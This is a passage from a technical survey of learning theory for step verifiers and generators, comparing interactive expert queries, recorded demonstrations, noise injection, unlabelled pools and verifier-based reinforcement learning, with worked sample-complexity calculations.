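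The bound ε_s on wrong answers holds even if the generators are not α-good, because the learner measures soundness errors over all problems, including those the generators are bad at. A poor generator only makes the system abstain more often. But because ε_s is a fraction of all problems, the error rate among the answers given can be much higher. If a system abstains on 99% of problems and returns wrong answers on 0.1%, a tenth of its answers are wrong.

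### From a mistake bound to an error rate

A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner makes during training, but it doesn't determine which version of the verifier to keep. The last version may be untested, because the learner may have updated the verifier on the final problem.

Littlestone (1989), in *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, solved this problem for independent labelled examples. The method runs the online learner, collects the hypotheses it uses, and picks the one that does best on fresh examples. The learner should be *conservative*, meaning that it changes its hypothesis only after an error, so a mistake bound of M means at most M changes. Any learner with a mistake bound can be made conservative by showing it only the examples it got wrong. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) points out that the mistake bound still holds because those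 examples are also a legal sequence.

A simpler method, the *longest survivor*, keeps the first hypothesis that gets (1/ε) log(M/δ) examples right in a row. The chance that it keeps a hypothesis with an error rate above ε is at most about δ, by the same count of surviving candidates as for random traces. The method may need (M/ε) log(M/δ) examples, which is 7,600 for M = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Littlestone's method needs on the order of (M + log(1/δ))/ε examples, or about 1,030 for the same values, ignoring constant factors. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) describes Littlestone's method as considerably more complicated than a newer technique with the same bound, because it has to store every hypothesis and set data aside for the final choice.

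Reasoning steps are not independent examples, because each proposal depends on what came before. Balcan and colleagues therefore treat a whole session as one example. The problems come independently from the same source, and the generators start each one with an empty history, so each version of the verifier has a fixed probability of a soundness error per session and a fixed probability of a completeness error. Steps within a session can depend on each other in any way, because the mistake bounds hold for any sequence.

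The rest of the proof is a counting argument. With M_s = 1, M_c = 99 and ε = 0.1, it goes like this.

1. The first batch has at least 8M/ε = 8,000 problems.
2. Suppose every version of the verifier is too inaccurate, with either a soundness error rate of at least 0.05% or a completeness error rate of at least 4.95%. These are half the two targets.
3. At least half of the sessions, or 4,000, then use versions with the same fault. If the fault is soundness, one expects at least 4,000 × 0.0005 = 2 soundness errors. If it is completeness, one expects at least 4,000 × 0.0495 = 198 completeness errors.
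4. The learner cannot make more than 1 error of the first kind or 99 of the second. Both limits are half the expected number, and a version of the Chernoff bound for dependent events limits the chance of falling so far short.
5. So, with high probability, at least one version has both error rates below half their targets.

The learner then uses the second batch to find such a version. It accepts any version whose observed error rates are both at most three quarters of their targets. A version whose true rates are both below half their targets will very likely pass, and one with either true rate above its target will very likely fail. The second batch must be large when errors are rare. At a target of 0.1%, the learner needs 1,000 problems to expect one soundness error, which is why the theorem contains the factor M/(min(M_s, M_c) + 1).

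Step 4 has a gap when M_s is small. When two errors are expected, one or none occurs about 40% of the time, so 8,000 problems aren't enough for 95% confidence. The algorithm uses a first batch of 8(M/ε + log(2/δ)) problems, and the confidence term adds only about 30 of them. Littlestone's bound divides that term by ε as well, and a small M_s requires still more problems. The theorem's total seems to be safe, since its second term is large enough to cover a bigger first batch.

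### What it costs, and what it assumes

The formula for expert questions implies that the first batch of about 8,000 problems could need up to 3.2 million labels. With one generator, 20 steps and 20 tries per step, a session can contain 400 proposals, and the expert labels all of them.

Testing requires more labels. With all hidden constants set to 1, the second batch has about 3,800 problems, and up to 100 versions of the verifier are tested on each one. If every session ends with a complete trace, the expert checks 20 steps per session, or 7.6 million labels in total. If every session runs to its limit, the total is about 152 million, which matches the theorem's formula. At ten seconds per label, 7.6 million labels would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

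These are upper limits, and storing labels would keep the expert from judging the same step twice. But no reasonable saving would reduce the number to what a few mathematicians could supply. The scheme looks practical only where labels are easy to get, as when a program can answer the questions from a complete file of correct solutions. Smaller mistake bounds would also help, since the number of labels grows roughly with the square of M when one of the two bounds is small.

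With so many labels, the assumption that the expert never errs becomes hard to satisfy. An expert who is right 99.9% of the time would give about 7,600 wrong labels out of 7.6 million. If the learner discards every verifier inconsistent with a label, a single wrong label could eliminate the correct verifier, and the mistake bounds would no longer apply.

Computation is another obstacle. To reach the best possible mistake bounds, the learner has to work out, for each proposal, how hard the remaining class of verifiers would be to learn after a YES and after a NO. This is infeasible for a neural network, which has too many possible settings to list. Balcan and colleagues say that their algorithms may not be computationally efficient, and they suggest looking for particular classes for which efficient versions exist.

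The user also has to know α, because it sets the number of tries. Setting it too low wastes proposals and labels, while setting it too high makes the system abstain unnecessarily. Suppose the user assumes α = 0.3 and allows 20 tries per step, but the generator's true probability is 0.1 at every step. Even with a perfect verifier, the system gets through any one step with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, about 88%, and through all 20 steps only about 7% of the time. The answers it gives would still be correct, but it would abstain on the other 93% of problems.

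A single value of α has to hold at every step, including the hardest. A generator that is right 90% of the time on routine algebra but 1% of the time on the one step that needs an idea is 0.01-good, so the formula allows 600 tries at every step, including the easy ones. The system also cannot backtrack, so a step stays in the solution once the verifier accepts it. Balcan and colleagues ask whether similar guarantees are possible with success probabilities that vary by step, or with limited backtracking and search.

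## What expert demonstrations do guarantee

On the checking problem that Balcan and colleagues constructed, a learner that studies recordings can match the sum of the interactive learner's two error rates, up to logarithmic factors, but it cannot match both rates. Recordings also support other guarantees, whose strength depends on the class of verifiers and on whether the recordings contain verdicts or worked solutions.

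### The total error of a cloned verifier

Suppose the learner picks any verifier in its class that agrees with every verdict in m transcripts. The following derivation bounds the probability that this verifier makes an error of either kind on a new problem. It combines the first-disagreement argument of Ross and Bagnell with the method that Balcan and colleagues used in 2025 for traces from a fixed source.

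1. Take a new problem and imagine two sessions on it, one run by the expert and one by the cloned verifier, with the same random draws for the generator. The sessions stay identical until the first disagreement, so the cloned verifier errs somewhere in its own session exactly when it disagrees with some verdict in the expert's session.
2. The expert's session comes from the same source as the m recordings. What matters is how often a verifier that fits m recordings disagrees with the next one.
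3. If a session has at most K verdicts, the recordings contain at most mK. A class of VC dimension d can label that many cases in at most (emK/d)^d ways, so it behaves roughly like a finite class of that size. The earlier count of surviving candidates then gives an error probability of order (d/m) log(emK/d).

The logarithm is large enough to matter. With d = 100, 10,000 recordings and 400 verdicts in each, the formula gives about 12%, while d/m alone is 1%.

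The derivation only works if the expert never errs, the class contains both the expert's verdict function and the cloned verifier, and the problems, generator and retry rules are the same in use as in the recordings. Updating the generator after recording makes step 2 fail, because new sessions no longer come from the same source. The bound counts problems with at least one error, so it doesn't limit the number of errors after the first on a problem.

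Interaction cannot reduce the total error much further in general, as Balcan and colleagues showed with the n rare problems described earlier. Suppose half of the doubtful steps are wrong, and at least half of the wrong steps and half of the right ones are missing from practice. If the verifier accepts a fraction q of the missing steps, it accepts at least nq/4 wrong steps on average and rejects at least n(1 − q)/4 right ones. Each rare problem comes up with probability 1/(8m), and the generator proposes the doubtful step half the time, so the combined rate of wrong answers and abstentions is at least n/(64m), whatever q is. The separation between recordings and queries therefore concerns only how the total error divides between wrong answers and abstentions.

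### Never accepting a wrong step

A cloned verifier can have zero soundness error if it keeps every candidate verdict function that fits the recordings and accepts a step only when all of them accept it. The expert's verdict function is one of those candidates, so any step they all accept is right. This holds even when the generator, after a refusal, proposes steps unlike any in the recordings.

This guarantee requires the verifier to refuse many proposals. In the problem that Balcan and colleagues constructed, the generator has to find only one correct step, and at least seven eighths of its first proposals come from a pool of at least 8m possible steps, only one of which is wrong. The m recordings contain one proposal each, so they show at most an eighth of the pool. Unless they include the wrong step, it could be any of the steps they don't show, and the verifier has to refuse all of those.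 The probability that it refuses a correct step on the generator's first proposal is then about 7/8 × 7/8, or 77%.

In 2025, Balcan and colleagues worked out the general price for a learner that sees one random correct trace per problem and no wrong ones. For a finite class H, the all-must-accept verifier rejects correct traces at a rate of at most

(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof resembles the earlier count of surviving candidates, but it counts groups of candidates. Take a group whose members, between them, would wrongly reject at least a fraction ε of correct traces. The whole group survives m traces with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^|H| groups, and the logarithm of that number is |H| ln 2. With 1,024 candidates, a target of 1% and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 71,000 traces. A verifier that may make both kinds of error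 needs about 1,000 labelled ones.

For some classes, no learning method avoids this linear growth. Suppose there is a single problem whose possible solutions fall into |H| equal groups. The solutions in one group are all wrong, and the rest are correct. Each candidate verifier rejects a different group. After the learner sees |H|/4 random correct solutions, at least 3|H|/4 groups remain unseen, and the wrong group is equally likely to be any of them. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions must accept some from at least about |H|/4 unseen groups, so it accepts a wrong solution with probability at least about one third.

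Even with interaction, an online learner that must never make a soundness error could end up refusing nine correct steps in the earlier ten-step example. The interactive learner gains its advantage by risking one soundness error.

Some classes can be learned from far fewer traces. A class is *intersection-closed* if, for any two of its verifiers, it also contains the verifier that accepts exactly what both accept. For example, suppose each step of a proof applies one of ten axioms, and each candidate verifier allows a different subset of them. There are again 1,024 candidates, but the all-must-accept verifier allows exactly the axioms that appear in correct traces. Balcan and colleagues show that for intersection-closed classes the number of traces grows with the VC dimension, which is 10 in this example. Ignoring constants, about 1,300 traces are enough for the same target, instead of 71,000.

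For such classes, the separation between recordings and queries disappears. By the derivation above, the cloned verifier rejects a correct step on only about d/m of problems, up to logarithmic factors, and it never accepts a wrong one. This result does not apply to the constructed problem because its candidates all reject the same number of steps. A verifier that accepts only the steps two different candidates both accept would reject more steps than any candidate does, so it is not in the class.

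### When every correct solution is on file

If a learner has every correct solution to each practice problem, it can generate its own examples of wrong steps. It arranges the solutions in a tree that branches wherever they differ. A step that leaves the tree matches no correct solution, so the learner can list every such step and label it NO.

Suppose each problem has at most k correct solutions of T steps, and there are |Σ| possible steps. Each practice problem then yields at most kT|Σ| labelled prefixes. Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier that fits them all makes no errors of either kind on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new problems, given a number of practice problems of order

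(1/ε)(d log(kT|Σ|) + log(1/δ)).

This guarantee covers every possible trace for those problems, wherever it comes from. A history-dependent generator can therefore react to refusals in any way without causing further errors on those problems. No expert or generator needs to take part in training. But ε covers both kinds of error together, so the theorem gives no way to trade one for the other.

If each problem has three solutions of 20 steps, and there are 50,000 possible steps, each problem yields up to three million labelled prefixes, and the logarithm in the bound is about 15. If a step can be any string of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the logarithm rises only to about 220, but there are too many departures to list. The file would then be useful only for answering a learner's questions, as described earlier.

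If each problem has exactly one correct solution, a verifier of this kind can also be used to solve problems by testing every possible first step until it accepts one, then every possible second step, and so on. But when problems have many correct solutions, learning to solve them and learning to check solutions require very different amounts of data.

### Learning to answer from worked solutions

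Most collections of worked solutions contain one solution per problem, although a problem may have millions. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what a learner can do with such data if it only has to answer new questions correctly. The paper treats a whole answer as a single action. An unknown *criterion* from a known class R determines which answers are correct. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and may give any correct answer to a new one.

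The usual training method is *likelihood maximisation*, which picks the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. This is cloning with log loss, so it works well if the expert's policy belongs to a small class Π. But Π must then model the expert's habits, including choice of method, wording and punctuation. Joshi and colleagues argue that it is more reasonable to assume a small class of criteria, and they show that likelihood maximisation can fail under that assumption.

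One failure occurs when the method searches all policies whose answers are correct under some criterion. Suppose the true criterion accepts only the answer 0, while another accepts both 0 and 1. The expert then always answers 0. Both criteria fit the data, and a policy that answers 1 on a new question is as likely as one that answers 0. If nearly all test questions are new, the learner can be wrong nearly all the time.

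Likelihood maximisation fails in a different way if the search is restricted to one policy per criterion, which picks uniformly among the answers that the criterion accepts. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers. The true criterion accepts 101 of them, a false one accepts 100, and the expert always gives the one answer that both accept. The false criterion's policy gives that answer with probability 1/100, and the true criterion's policy gives it with probability 1/101, so likelihood maximisation selects the false criterion's policy. The learner is then right 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it is trained on.

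Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that instead keeps a weight for each criterion, starting at 1. For each training question, it works as follows.

1. Give the answer for which the criteria that accept it have the largest total weight.
2. Look at the expert's answer, and set the weight of every criterion that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of every criterion that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's.

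The learner sees a correct answer from the expert but never finds out whether its own answer was correct. It still makes at most log₂ |R| mistakes. The learner chose the answer whose accepting criteria have the most total weight, so step 3 never adds more weight than step 2 removes, and the total never rises above |R|. The true criterion always accepts the expert's answer, so it never loses weight, and its weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong. After M mistakes, its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed |R|. With 1,024 criteria, the learner therefore makes at most ten mistakes. Without the doubling, a majority vote among the surviving criteria can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

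For each new question, the learner picks one of its m versions at random. If the expert is always correct, the learner's error rate is at most (16 log |R| + 12 log(2/δ))/m. With 1,024 criteria (|R| = 1,024) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), about 15,500 demonstrations guarantee an error rate of at most 1%. If the expert is sometimes wrong, the learner can still come close to the expert's success rate, but the gap may shrink only in proportion to 1/√m. If the learner may give k answers and needs only one to be correct, a modified learner makes at most log_{k+1} |R| mistakes, which is five for 1,024 criteria and k = 3.

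This method succeeds without cloning the expert. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a criterion that accepts every answer to every question. The learner needs no data to answer correctly, but if there are infinitely many questions, no amount of data would let it reproduce the expert's choices.

Answering is also easier than checking. In the single-problem example with |H| groups of solutions, a learner can always answer correctly by repeating a solution it has seen, but training a verifier that never accepts a wrong solution takes a number of examples proportional to |H|. A generator can choose an answer that most of the surviving criteria accept, whereas a verifier has to judge whatever it receives. Worked solutions can therefore be enough to train a good generator but not a good verifier.

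The method isn't practical as stated for large models. A network with a billion 32-bit parameters has up to 2^(32 billion) settings, and the learner would need a weight for each.

### Stopping when conditions change

These guarantees, except the one for a complete file of solutions, assume that the learner faces the same conditions in use as in the recordings. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) allows the environment to change arbitrarily but lets the learner stop partway through a run. The learner has m recordings of the expert's states and actions in the old environment and n recordings of only the states in the new one. Dashcam footage from a new city, for example, shows where expert drivers went but not how they steered.

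The learner has to meet two requirements. *Completeness* means that it rarely stops in the old environment. *Soundness* means that, in the new environment, its cost before stopping is close to what the expert would incur under the same stopping rule. Completeness is needed to rule out a learner that always stops, which would be perfectly sound but useless.

For deterministic policies, their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows.

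1. Keep every policy that matches all the recorded actions, and choose one of them to act.
2. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of other surviving policies as *validators*.
3. In use, follow the acting policy while every validator agrees with it, and stop at the first disagreement.

If every surviving policy were a validator, the expert's policy would be among them, so the learner would always stop before departing from the expert. But this is the all-must-accept rule again, which can cause far too many stops. Goel and colleagues show that a few validators catch most departures. Suppose that K validators and the expert's policy are all random draws from the same distribution. By symmetry, the expert's policy disagrees with the acting policy before any validator does with probability at most 1/(K + 1). The minimax theorem from game theory extends this to a fixed,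 unknown expert policy. So 99 validators miss about 1% of departures on the recorded runs, regardless of the length of a run or the number of candidate policies.

When m = n, the stopping rate in the old environment and the extra cost in the new one (as a fraction of the largest possible cost) are both of order √(log |Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors. With log |Π| = 14 and 14,000 recordings of each kind, that is about 3%. In an unchanged environment, the corresponding rate for cloning, log |Π|/n, is 0.1%. The slower rate is unavoidable in general for deterministic policies. If policies can be random, Goel and colleagues prove that reducing both quantities to ε can take on the order of 1/ε³ labelled examples, even when each run has only one decision.

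Given enough recordings from the new environment, using ten times as many validators reduces the bound on extra cost by about a factor of ten but makes the bound on unnecessary stops ten times as large. The bound on stops applies only in the old environment. In the new one, the learner may stop at the start of every run if the surviving policies disagree there.

A cloned verifier could use the same rule and return "I don't know" when its validators disagree, instead of refusing the step and asking the generator for another. A mistaken refusal would then often end the session before the generator could react. Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the expert takes over when the learner stops. The learner must then avoid stopping in a situation that even an expert cannot recover from.

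## Between fixed recordings and live queries

Interactive learning gives a learner three things that recordings of an expert do not. The expert labels cases that its own correct verdicts would never have led to (*coverage*). The learner can choose which cases the expert labels (*selection*). New cases arise in response to earlier verdicts (*adaptivity*). A training method can have one of these without the others, so we can ask which of them the results depend on.

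Selection plays no part in Balcan and colleagues' training procedure, because the expert labels every proposal in a session. That leaves coverage, adaptivity, and the practical question of whether a live expert must be present.

### Stored solutions in place of the expert

The program that Balcan and colleagues propose in place of a live expert labels a prefix YES exactly when it begins one of the stored correct solutions. Take the problem 2(x + 3) = 14, and suppose that an expert would accept three solutions and no others:

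- Solution A: x + 3 = 7, then x = 4.
- Solution B: 2x + 6 = 14, then 2x = 8, then x = 4.
- Solution C: 2x + 6 = 14, then x + 3 = 7, then x = 4.

During training, the generator proposes 2x + 6 = 14. Solutions B and C begin this way, so the program labels the step YES. If the provisional verifier wrongly rejects it, the generator might propose 2x + 3 = 14 instead. No stored solution begins with that step, so the program labels it NO. Nobody had to record this mistake in advance. The file provides coverage, and training is adaptive because the generator reacts to the provisional verifier.

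The rule works only if the expert judges progress as well as validity. An expert who judged only validity would also accept steps like 14 = 14, and therefore more padded versions of each solution than could be stored.

Now suppose the file omits solution C by mistake. After 2x + 6 = 14, the generator divides both sides by 2 and correctly proposes x + 3 = 7, but the program labels this step NO. If the class contains only verifiers that treat division by 2 the same way everywhere, none of them fits labels that accept it as a first step and reject it as a second. Realizability then fails, so the mistake bounds no longer apply.

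These labelling errors all go in one direction, because the program never labels a wrong step YES as long as every stored solution is correct. When the learner tests its candidate verifiers on the second batch of problems, the program counts every wrong trace a verifier accepts as a soundness error, since no wrong trace is in the file. It also counts accepted traces that are correct but missing from the file, so missing solutions can make the measured rate of wrong answers too high but not too low. If the generator finishes with an unlisted solution on 5% of problems, a perfect verifier will appear to return wrong answers on that 5%, and a learner with a target of 0.1% would discard it.

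The file must cover both batches of practice problems, nearly 12,000 in the earlier example. It doesn't need to cover the problems that users bring later. So the interactive guarantee doesn't require a live expert if something else can correctly label whatever the learner causes the generator to propose.

### Recordings with deliberate disturbances

Recordings can also cover the aftermath of mistakes if someone introduces mistakes while the expert is in control. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) developed this idea for robots in *DART*. In the driving example, a computer would add small random disturbances to the steering while the expert drives. The car drifts, the driver corrects it, and the recording stores what the driver intended to do in each position. The learner gets examples of recovery without having to drive.

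The disturbances should resemble the mistakes that the finished policy will make, but nobody knows those mistakes before training. The algorithm therefore works in rounds:

1. Record some demonstrations with the current noise.
2. Train a policy on all the demonstrations so far.
3. Compare the policy's actions with the expert's in the recorded states, and give the noise the same pattern as the differences.
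4. Scale the noise so that the total disturbance in a run matches a guess at the finished policy's total error.
5. Record more demonstrations with the new noise, and repeat.

If a run has T steps and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's expected loss on its own runs differs from its loss on the disturbed recordings by at most T√(D/2). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the distribution of disturbed expert runs accounts for the learner's runs. Laskey and colleagues prove that adding Gaussian noise to a deterministic expert reduces D whenever the learner makes any errors. Noise brings no improvement if the learner can copy the expert perfectly and has enough data.

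On four simulated walking tasks, DART performed about as well as DAgger. On the most complex, a humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. When four people trained a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART did 62% better on average than behaviour cloning.

A false refusal is the verifier's equivalent of a nudge to the steering wheel. The expert judges a step correct and the recording keeps the label YES, but the generator receives a NO. The calculation below applies false refusals to the problem that Balcan and colleagues constructed to make behaviour cloning fail. It is derived from the two papers but appears in neither.

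In that problem, a session ends when the verifier accepts one step. The generator normally draws from a small pool of n steps with probability n/(8m), and otherwise from a large pool of at least 8m steps. Here m is the number of recordings and is at least n. Exactly one step in the large pool is wrong. After receiving a NO on a correct step, the generator proposes this hidden wrong step half the time. Ordinary recordings include the hidden step with probability at most 1/8. Without its label, a learner that refuses the unseen steps in the large pool rejects many correct ones. A learner that accepts them accepts the hidden step too, and the generator proposes that step half the time after any wrong refusal in the small pool. Accepting every unseen step in the small pool would avoid those refusals, but it would let in the wrong steps there. Now suppose that, in the recorded sessions, the generator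 receives a NO on each correct step with probability 0.1.

1. The first proposal is correct at least 90% of the time. It meets a false refusal with probability 0.1, and the next proposal is then the hidden step with probability 0.5. Each recording therefore contains the hidden step, labelled NO, with probability at least 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.5%.
2. The probability that all m recordings miss it is at most 0.955^m. That is about 1% for 100 recordings and 0.01% for 200.
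3. After seeing the hidden step, the learner knows that every other step in the large pool is correct. It accepts all of those, and refuses any step in the small pool that it has not seen labelled YES. It then never accepts a wrong step.
4. It can still refuse a correct step from the small pool. This happens only if the first correct proposal in a session comes from that pool, which has probability at most n/(8m). (The small pool has a larger share of wrong steps, so retries after a wrong proposal don't raise this probability.)
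5. If the recordings miss the hidden step, the learner accepts the whole large pool. The bound in step 4 still holds, and the soundness error rate is at most 1.

Averaged over training, the soundness error rate is therefore at most 0.955^m, and the completeness error rate is at most n/(8m). For example, suppose the small pool has 297 steps, and each verifier in the class rejects 99 of them and one step in the large pool. The class then has a VC dimension of 99 + 1 = 100. With 10,000 recordings, the learner rejects a correct step on at most 0.4% of problems, and its chance of ever accepting a wrong step is negligible. These rates are at least as good as the interactive learner's, which are of order 1/m and d/m.

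This is consistent with their theorem, whose recordings come only from sessions where the generator received correct verdicts. The learner in the construction fails because it lacks one label, for a step that appears only after a false refusal. Random false refusals produce that step without anyone consulting the learner, so the construction shows a need for coverage of error states more than for adaptive questions.

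Other generators would be harder to cover. If the hidden step appeared only after three false refusals in a row, only about one recording in 2,000 would show it with the same noise. If each correct step led to a different wrong step when refused, random refusals would be spread over many steps, while the finished verifier might keep refusing the same few. Following DART, one could issue false refusals mainly where the current verifier tends to make them. But each batch of recordings would then depend on the verifier trained on the previous batch, which is already a slow form of interaction.

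Laskey and colleagues also assume that noise does not affect the expert's behaviour, though they admit this may not hold for people. The assumption seems easier to satisfy with a human grader, who can label proposals without seeing which verdicts the generator received.

### Choosing cases and creating them

The noise calculation leaves open what selection and adaptivity are worth on their own. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, answers this for a simple family of verifiers. (Sharma is also one of the five authors of *Verify to Amplify*.)

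Each case is a point on a circle. Each verifier accepts one half of the circle and rejects the other. The class has M = 2^m verifiers, which differ only in the rotation of the accepted half, spaced in equal steps over a quarter turn. Here m is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out one of the M verifiers, not the number of practice problems. Neighbouring verifiers disagree on a fraction 1/(2M) of the circle. The learner's error must be at most 1/(8M), so no single answer from the learner is accurate enough for two neighbours.

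Sharma compares three ways to train a learner. In the first, the learner receives random accepted cases, which stand in for successful solution demonstrations. In the second, the learner inspects a random pool of unlabelled cases and chooses which ones the expert labels. In the third, a generator uses the earlier verdicts to produce each new case. The table gives the numbers for M = 1,024, so m = 10, at 95% confidence.

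| Training data | Labels or demonstrations from the expert | Cases the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations | Between 2,358 and 7,555 demonstrations | The same number, all accepted |
| Labels chosen from a random pool | 10 verdicts | Between 2,358 and about 81,000 |
| Interactive verification | 10 verdicts | 10 |

The ranges come from upper and lower bounds. If δ is the allowed chance of failure, the number of demonstrations needed lies between M ln(1/(2δ)) and 2M ln(2/δ). The pool needs at least M ln(1/(2δ)) cases, and 8M ln((M − 1)/δ) are enough. So the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to M, while the other two methods use only m = log₂ M verdicts.

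The lower bounds compare two neighbouring verifiers whose accepted halves overlap almost entirely. A random accepted case falls outside the overlap with probability only 1/(2M), and until a demonstration does, the demonstrations are equally likely under both verifiers. Similarly, the verifiers disagree on only a fraction 1/(2M) of the cases in a random pool. If the pool contains none of those cases, labelling all of it would not distinguish the verifiers.

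Choosing which cases to have labeled lets the learner use binary search. Each position in the list of verifiers has a short arc of the circle where one verdict shows whether the correct verifier comes before or after it. The learner asks about a case in the arc for the middle position, discards half the verifiers, and repeats with the rest. Ten verdicts reduce 1,024 candidates to one, and fewer cannot reliably do so, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible combinations. A pool must be large enough to contain a case in every arc the search might use, whereas an interactive generator can produce a case in the right arc.

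Selection therefore cuts the expert's work from thousands of demonstrations to ten verdicts, and adaptivity then cuts the number of cases from thousands to ten. If a language model can easily generate cases and the expert is a mathematician, most of the saving comes from selection.

However, this separation differs from the one Balcan and colleagues proved. It doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error, and its demonstrations contain no rejected steps. Its generator also produces whichever case the search needs, whereas the generator in *Verify to Amplify* only reacts to verdicts. The size of the gap depends on how much error is acceptable. With 1,024 verifiers, the learner's error has to be below about 0.012%. If an error of 5% were acceptable, far fewer demonstrations would be enough.

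Sharma gives a second example where the only problem is coverage. The expert always demonstrates the same step, which both of two possible verifiers accept. In use, the learner must judge a different step, on which the verifiers disagree. No number of demonstrations helps, and the learner is wrong at least half the time on one of the two verifiers. With a random pool, the learner would need only one label, after waiting two cases on average. A learner that only had to produce a correct step could still copy the demonstrated one.

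### When a random pool is enough

Sharma's main theorem concerns verifiers that compute a weighted sum of n numerical features and accept a case if the sum is positive. A *membership query* lets the learner make up any combination of features and ask for its label. With such queries, the number of labels needed for an error rate of ε grows roughly like n log(1/ε), whatever the distribution of cases. A learner restricted to a random pool can nearly match this if the distribution meets two conditions:

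- For any choice of weights, the probability that a random case gives a sum of exactly zero is itself zero.
- Random cases eventually come as close as one likes to every direction in feature space, or to its exact opposite. (The opposite is just as useful because reversing every feature reverses the verdict.)

The number of labels is then at most of order n log³n · log(n/(εδ)) and does not otherwise depend on the distribution. To replace a made-up case, the learner waits for a random one that points in nearly the same or the opposite direction and asks for its label. This could give a wrong answer if the boundary between YES and NO runs between the two cases, so the learner uses unlabelled data to estimate how close a match it needs. The search procedure also tolerates wrong answers very near the boundary.

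If either condition fails, there are distributions for which a pool learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, even with an unlimited pool, while a learner that can choose its queries freely needs only about log(1/ε).

Learning from a pool can take a lot of unlabelled data. With ten features and evenly spread directions, only about one random case in four billion lies within 0.1 radians of a chosen direction or its opposite. Sharma proves that with three or more features, for any number of unlabelled cases set in advance, there is a distribution meeting both conditions on which the learner again needs about 1/ε labels. An adaptive generator can reduce the number of cases generated, but not the number of labels, by aiming its proposals at the direction the learner needs next.

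Sharma also applies the theorem to verifiers that guide a generator. Suppose that, at each decision, no kind of case is more than C times as common under a perfect verifier as in the pool. Then the learned verifier can, with high probability, match the perfect one throughout a session using a number of labels that grows only with the logarithm of C times the number of decisions. The pool need not cover what happens after a mistake, because the guarantee only limits the chance of a first mistake. The guarantee therefore gives one total for both kinds of error, as the bound for a cloned verifier does.

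The theorem is hard to apply directly to language models because it assumes that a weighted sum of known features gives the correct verdict on every case. The zero-sum condition also fails, for n ≥ 2, if the learner turns each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers. Individual texts then have positive probability, and for any one of them, some choice of weights gives a sum of exactly zero. Sharma shows that the pool used for labels can violate this condition, but the cases used to measure error must satisfy it. Sharma therefore calls the application a geometric model and makes no claim about the features that real language models compute.

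## Training the generator: expert solutions versus verifier feedback

So far the generator has stayed fixed while an expert helped to train the verifier. Developers of language models also want to improve the generator, using either expert solutions or a checker's verdicts on its attempts. Theorem 4.5 of *Verify to Amplify*, which separates recordings from queries, does not cover this case because its recordings contain verdicts but no worked solutions, and its two error rates are those of a verifier. Joshi and colleagues also showed that learning to answer can take far fewer examples than learning to check. Comparing the two ways of training a generator therefore requires separate theorems and experiments.

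### What each method shows the model

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) on expert traces is behaviour cloning with log loss. The model trains on problems paired with correct traces written by people or a stronger model (using a stronger model's traces is called *distillation*). Training raises the probability of each recorded token, a word or part of a word, given the recorded tokens before it, so the model gets no training on continuing from a prefix it generated itself.

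*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses the model's own traces. In a common version, each round works as follows.

1. The model writes several traces for one problem.
2. A checker scores each trace, usually 1 if the final answer matches a known answer and 0 otherwise.
3. Training raises the probability of traces that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

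If three of eight attempts at √(y − 1) = 4 end in the correct answer, y = 17, those three become more probable and the other five less so. If all eight end in the wrong answer y = 9, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, whereas SFT would still supply a correct trace.

In *on-policy distillation*, the model again generates the traces, but a teacher model supplies next-token probabilities at every position. This closely resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the expert.

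### Scored attempts against expert traces

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, proved that scored attempts can be worth more than the same number of expert traces. They compare two kinds of learner, which start from the same pre-trained base model and may use up to H tokens on each problem:

- A *verifier-free* learner gets n correct traces from an expert and no scores.
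- A *verifier-based* learner gets n traces from the base model, with an annotator's score for each, and no expert traces.

A trace earns nothing until it reaches the correct solution, and then it earns one point for each token left in the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a trace that reaches the solution at token 300 earns about 700 points, so the reward depends on speed as well as correctness. The expert is the best policy within a fixed statistical distance κ of the base model. In practice, the expert could be the base model with its wrong answers filtered out.

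The result depends on two properties of the base model. *Heterogeneity*, written σ, measures how much the reward depends on the model's random choices. If the expert took over after a given token, the expected reward would depend on which token had been chosen. The variance of this expected reward over the possible choices, summed over all H tokens, is σ². A model that sometimes solves a problem directly and sometimes after long detours has a large σ.

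*Anti-concentration* means that on every problem, the base model has at least a fixed probability c of exceeding its average reward by σ√κ or more. Suppose the average on one problem is 350 points, σ is 260 and κ is 0.5. The margin is then about 184 points, so if c = 1/4, at least a quarter of the model's traces on that problem must earn about 534 points or more.

When σ grows in proportion to H, any verifier-free learner falls short of the expert by at least order H/√n in the worst case. If the base model is also anti-concentrated, a verifier-based learner falls short by at most order

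H log(|R|/δ) / (cn),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure.

The slower rate comes from randomness in the expert. When the expert is deterministic, σ = 0 and Foster, Block and Misra's cloning bound already falls like 1/n. Suppose instead that the expert takes a quick route on some runs and a slow one on others. A cloning learner can estimate how often the expert takes each route only to within about 1/√n, and if it takes the slow route too often, it loses up to H points on each extra slow run. Without rewards, the learner can't determine that it should always take the quick route.

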